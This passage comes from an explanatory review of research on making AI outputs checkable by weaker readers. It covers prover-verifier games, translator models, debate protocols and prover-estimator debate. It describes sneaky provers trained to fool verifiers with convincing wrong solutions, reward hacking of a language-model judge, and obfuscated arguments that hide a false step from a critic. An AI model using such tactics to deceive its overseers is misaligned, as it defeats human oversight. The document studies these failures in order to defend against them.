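| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Share graded 7 or higher | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 37% | 41% |
| Incorrect answers | 40% | 29% |

Of the original responses with the worst grades, 71 per cent had led to wrong answers. Jose replied that the criticism was convincing and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims.

Jose still defended a narrower point, that illegible text may help a model even if legible text would help it more. Deleting a passage tests whether it helps the model. To test whether it has to be unreadable, one must replace it with a clear passage that performs the same computation. In the terms used for finished outputs, the computation may be necessary while the wording is gratuitous. The rerun suggests this for DeepSeek-R1, which did better when its reasoning was readable, but the faulty installation may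 have caused both the nonsense and the errors. The rerun also doesn't answer the question for other models. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", and a faulty host is a less likely explanation there.

### Whether longer reasoning is easier to follow

Longer reasoning could help readers by including steps that a strong model does not need to write down, or it could bury those steps in repetition. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested this with small models as the readers. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 models on mathematics, science and logic questions. They then gave two weaker models longer and longer openings of successful traces and had them try to finish the problem. The original model scored higher when the weaker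 models succeeded more often.

Length and this score had a correlation of 0.68. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, wrote fairly concisely and ranked second to last. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which wrote at length and often repeated itself, ranked first. But length did not fully explain the ranking. Magistral and Gemma-3-27B tied for second in brevity, yet Magistral ranked last and Gemma eighth. The ranking also stayed broadly similar when Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length.

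They also planted errors in the reasoning and asked weak models to judge whether it was correct. In mathematics, the judges did better on reasoning from models with high scores, even after adjustment for length. On science questions, this link disappeared after the adjustment, probably because a reader cannot check a fact by following an argument.

A small model and a person may need different things from a text. Unlike the model, a person can get bored by the third repetition of a step or lose track in the middle of a long sentence. The comparison was also between different models, so it doesn't show what would happen if one model wrote more. Wang and Reid's pairs of short and long answers that follow the same plan would allow a cleaner test with human readers.

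Current training rewards do not seem to encourage reasoning that others can follow. Roytburg and colleagues scored the reasoning with three reward models. Among questions that every model had answered correctly, they found almost no relation between these scores and how much the reasoning helped the weaker readers. They suggest adding the weaker reader's success to the reward. Training would then reward a model for keeping a step that its reader needs, even if the model could do without it.

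## Training for outputs that can be checked

Every penalty described so far relies on a measure of complexity, and each measure either favours some outputs that people can't read or penalises material they need. A developer could instead reward a model when a weaker reader can tell its correct outputs from its wrong ones, without measuring complexity at all. The model could then keep any step that helps the reader find errors, however many tokens it takes. People are too slow to judge every output in a training run, so researchers usually use a small model as the reader.

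Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tested this on school-level word problems with models from the GPT-4 family. They wanted outputs to be legible, meaning that a reader can follow them well enough to find any error. For comparison, they trained a model solely to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

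### The prover-verifier game

In the game, a prover writes solutions and a verifier scores how convincing they are. Ideally, two conditions hold.

- Completeness: the prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

Real models can meet these conditions only approximately. Training includes an adversary for soundness, since a verifier that has seen only honest mistakes may accept any solution that looks tidy. Kirchner and colleagues therefore had one prover model play two roles, depending on its prompt. The helpful role was rewarded for correct, convincing solutions, and the sneaky role for incorrect, convincing ones. Training went in rounds, with a verifier that had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

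1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains in both roles against this verifier, until its wrong solutions in the sneaky role are as convincing as its right ones in the helpful role.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, both models return to their starting state, and the next round begins.

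Each round trains the verifier on the tricks that worked in the last one. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the sneaky prover calculated the father's age as 5 × 9 = 36, an arithmetic error. By round 3, its arithmetic was right, but it had multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which is harder to notice.

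The most effective reward put persuasion first. Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The reward was

R = v if v > 0 and the solution suits the role, −v if v > 0 and it does not, and −1 if v ≤ 0

In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores 0.5 above average gets a reward of 0.5, and a wrong one with the same score gets −0.5. A correct solution that scores below average gets −1, which is less than the convincing wrong solution gets. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first. With that reward, helpful and sneaky solutions remained easy to tell apart by style, which may have let the verifier learn to recognise the style without finding the errors.

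The verifier's size also mattered. When the verifier was another ten times smaller, training became unstable, and the prover wrote strings of phrases about introducing "useful notations" before reaching a wrong answer. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read. The researchers hadn't tuned the settings for these sizes, so the sizes themselves may not have caused the failures.

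### Whether people could check the solutions

In the main test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments without scratch paper or calculators. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as its training went on. By the end, they judged them about as well as solutions from the starting model, which had learned from human-written derivations, although the trained prover got many more problems right. Training against a small model therefore made solutions easier for people to check too, at least under time pressure on simple problems.

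The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions is weaker. In a pilot study, ten people got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. But they judged the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

The checkable solutions were not especially short. The starting model solved the problem about Shawna's father in two brief sentences. After five rounds of training, the helpful prover's solution was about three times as long, because it restated each fact before using it and named each quantity before calculating it. A length penalty would discourage this repetition, but it would also discourage the correctness-only model from solving the same problem several times.

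### The legibility tax

The game made outputs more legible but less accurate than training for correctness alone did, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the game improved accuracy half as much. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the original results at about 60 per cent for the game and 80 per cent for correctness-only training. Together, these figures imply that the model started at about 40 per cent.

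Several features of the experiment could have caused the loss even if legible solutions are not inherently harder to produce. The helpful and sneaky provers shared the same model weights, and the helpful prover's accuracy often fell towards the end of a round. The reward could also favour a convincing wrong answer over an unconvincing right one. Most importantly, the prover had to work out the answer in the same text that the verifier read, so a false start or a rough calculation that helped the prover might lower its score.

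Kirchner and colleagues recognised this last problem and said their estimate of the trade-off might be "overly pessimistic". They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to rewrite the result as a legible solution, much as people rewrite an output after it is finished.

### A separate solver and translator

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver, Llama-2-7b-chat, solely for correct answers, then froze its weights. A translator, started from the same base model, receives the problem and the solver's working and writes a solution for the verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer and make it convincing. In the sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

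This also changes what completeness requires. The verifier must accept a solution if its answer is correct, but the solver no longer has to be right every time. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator should still report the wrong answer, and the verifier should reject it.

| Training | Accuracy in the original experiment | Accuracy in Kim and Lee's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | About 40% (implied) | 9.6% |
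| Correctness only | About 80% | 57.0% |
| Prover-verifier game | About 60% | 22.3% |
| Separate solver and translator | Not tested | 56.9% |

When Kim and Lee reran the original game, they found an even larger loss of accuracy, with only about a quarter of the improvement from correctness-only training remaining. But they used different models, prompts and training algorithms, and they stopped at round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. The loss almost disappeared when they used a separate translator, which kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time on 1,024 test problems.

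The translator can see the solver's answer and earns reward for copying it, so the high accuracy is less surprising than it looks. Kim and Lee did no human tests, so we still need to test whether people can check the translated solutions. They report only that the solutions generally became shorter and better organised.

One of their examples shows why that isn't enough. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator wrote that yesterday's number was 42 and today's was 3 × 42 = 126, then answered 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote the same two steps and answered 126. The wrong answer follows more directly from the written working than the right one. The first version of the faithful solution was long-winded but included the addition.

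Kim and Lee also warn that separating the two goals may not be the only reason for their result. The original game gave the prover no chance to reason before writing its solution, which could have been another main cause of the tax. One could test this by training a single prover on both goals while letting it reason privately before writing each solution. If its accuracy recovered, the cause would be the lack of prior reasoning rather than the conflict between the goals.

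In either case, the tax seems to depend heavily on how the original experiment trained its model. A model can evidently keep its ability to solve these problems while another model writes up the answers. But the write-ups may lose legibility instead of accuracy, and nobody measured their legibility. School problems are also an easy test, because every correct answer has a short solution that people can follow. A translator might be unable to write a legible explanation of a chess win that takes hundreds of inexplicable moves.

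A translated solution also doesn't have to show how the solver found its answer, because the reward depends only on whether the final answers match. This matters mainly to someone who wants to know why the model reached its answer, not just check it.

### What a weaker checker misses

A reward from a weaker model works only if that model is hard to fool. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a language model as the judge. The judge's scores kept rising, but the trained model's accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training two models to argue against each other in front of the judge reduced this problem.

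Debate also helped in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, a 2026 study of programming, visual puzzles and Lean proofs. The study selected the best of many attempts instead of training the debaters, and used weaker models as judges. Where selection led to answers that exploited the judge, adding rounds of debate reduced this exploitation. Optimising both debaters gave no clear advantage over optimising one against a fixed critic, so most of the benefit may come from having any critic.

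A checker also needs enough knowledge of the subject. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of question-and-answer exchanges between a prover and a verifier, notes that a model verifier near the limit of its competence may reject sound arguments or miss flawed ones. The study's best results on graduate-level science questions came in chemistry and physics, where the verifier had enough knowledge to keep challenging the prover.

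A judge can make fewer mistakes of one kind without making fewer of the other. On the logic questions that Roytburg and colleagues used, a weak judge raised fewer false alarms about reasoning that had scored well for helping weaker models, which improved the game's completeness, but it caught no more of the planted errors, so soundness did not improve.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than the errors a strong model makes naturally. For GPT-OSS-120B's mathematical reasoning, the judge's score, which combines false alarms and missed errors, was 0.83 with planted errors and 0.47 with natural ones. The natural errors came from questions that most of the models got wrong, so their difficulty probably explains part of the drop.

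### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A longer output is harder to check because no reader has time to go through all of it. Debate was meant to solve this by letting a critic choose which part to examine. Suppose one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value, and the author replies by tracing the calculation. They narrow the dispute until they disagree only about which version of a library the program uses, which a human judge can look up without understanding the rest.

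Debate relies on the critic knowing where the error is. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions, and in *Debate update* they describe how a dishonest debater can keep the critic from finding the error by making an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is false, but neither can find the false step.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a large number whose prime factors nobody has publicly found. A fast test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these two claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range into smaller ones, and the opponent still won't know which ranges contain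 a factor.

A judge might learn to distrust this argument, because factoring is known to be hard. A more general method works in ordinary logic. To defend a false statement F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false. It is the second if A is true and the first if A is false, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.

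The debater can then defend each claim the same way, using new statements that neither side can settle. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false. Barnes and Christiano found that they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and apparently nothing distinguished these arguments from honest ones.

Honest arguments can be just as long. For two of their questions, Barnes and Christiano expanded less than half of the honest argument and already had about 30 steps in each. The largest disagreement they found over a final step was between probabilities of about 100 per cent and 96 per cent. A judge would often have to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater on such steps, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

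### A thousand steps

Suppose an honest argument has 1,000 steps, all sound, and a dishonest one has 1,000 steps with one false. An argument fails if any of its steps is false. The judge has time to check 50 randomly chosen steps and always judges them correctly.

The honest argument always passes. The dishonest one passes 95 per cent of the time, because the false step has only a 5 per cent chance of being among the 50 checked. If the judge began with even odds that an argument was dishonest, a clean check would lower that probability to about 49 per cent. The judge would need to check 900 steps to have a 90 per cent chance of finding the false one.

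The judge also cannot settle the matter by estimating how reliable the steps are. If errors are independent, a small difference in confidence about each step makes a large difference in confidence about the whole.

| Confidence in each step | Chance that all 1,000 are sound |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 90% |

Few people could tell whether they should be 99.9 or 99.99 per cent sure of a step in an unfamiliar subject.

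A length penalty scores both arguments the same. If the dishonest debater shortens the false argument to 800 steps, the penalty favours the false conclusion. An honest argument of 50 steps would help, because the judge could read all of it. But many true conclusions may have no argument that short. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often rely on concepts and intuitions from long experience, which they can't turn into a short chain of steps a layperson could verify.

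They conclude that a judge can trust two kinds of argument: those small enough to search for a single flaw, and those that remain correct unless they contain many flaws. Suppose the 1,000-step argument fails only if at least 100 steps are false. Then, if the argument fails, checking 50 steps at random gives a better than 99 per cent chance of finding a false one.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have one model, the prover, defend an answer. A second model, the estimator, acts as the critic, but it only has to judge how likely each part of the argument is to be true rather than find the flaw, as critics previously had to.

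1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few smaller claims that would together establish it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for these claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The prover picks one of the claims and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
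5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

In each round, the prover predicts the direction of the estimator's error, and gains if it is right or loses if it is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error. Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator can assign each part a 90 per cent probability of being true, and a probability of zero to all ten being true. If the prover picks a part and predicts that 90 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. The estimator can therefore reject the conclusion without finding the flaw.

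The proof shows that the estimator can do this with computation comparable to the prover's if each claim has few parts. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for claims with q parts, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

### Which honest arguments the protocol leaves out

A dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against a true claim. If all ten parts are true, it can still give each a probability of 90 per cent and insist that one of them is false. An honest prover can challenge the probability of any part as too low, but gains only 0.1, even though the estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion.

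Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable. Suppose the answer to each part changes with probability at most ε. A split is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most

ρ × ε

whatever the value of ε and however the changes are correlated. A small ρ means that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole.

For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. The claim fails if a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, are favourable in error. If a randomly chosen quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, each has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong and the claim always fails, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If a conclusion instead depends on all ten of its parts being true, one false part is enough to overturn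 it. When that part is chosen at random, each part has a 10 per cent chance of being false, so ρ is 10.

The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. An argument that splits each claim into ten parts over three levels has 1,000 final claims. If ρ is 4, ρ^d is 64. If every part is essential, ρ is 10 and ρ^d is 1,000, so debate is no more efficient than searching the whole argument. Splitting claims into two parts instead doesn't help, because a chain of 1,024 essential steps then has ten levels with ρ equal to 2, and 2^10 is 1,024.

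The protocol therefore leaves out correct arguments whose conclusions depend delicately on many steps, unless the prover can find a more robust argument for the same conclusion. The paper's main example is mathematical proofs. It suggests that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and reserve debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. When the prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them whether they are true or false, so an honest estimator can still defeat false arguments, but some true answers get no support. The guarantees hold on average over many questions, not for every debate. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability after three of the paper's authors found an error in the original main theorem.

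Stability can conflict with a simplicity penalty because it often comes from redundancy. In the drug example, the claim survives because it has more favourable studies than it needs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect an honest programmer in such a debate to supply many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one hardly matters. A length penalty based only on whether the conclusion follows would treat the extra tests and studies as gratuitous, but they are necessary if the output must also convince a reader who may be wrong about any single part.

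The first attempt to train models in this protocol failed. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long passages of text. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In one transcript, the smaller claims were barely related to the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave almost everything a probability near one half.

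Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models learn from reinforcement learning, and say it does not refute the theory. They also say the problem is structural and not just one of scale, but their experiments can't establish this, because the models were small, the debates shallow and the rewards noisy. They did not test obfuscated arguments, since the models failed to learn even without them.

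Public evidence from larger systems has not yet filled the gap. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.
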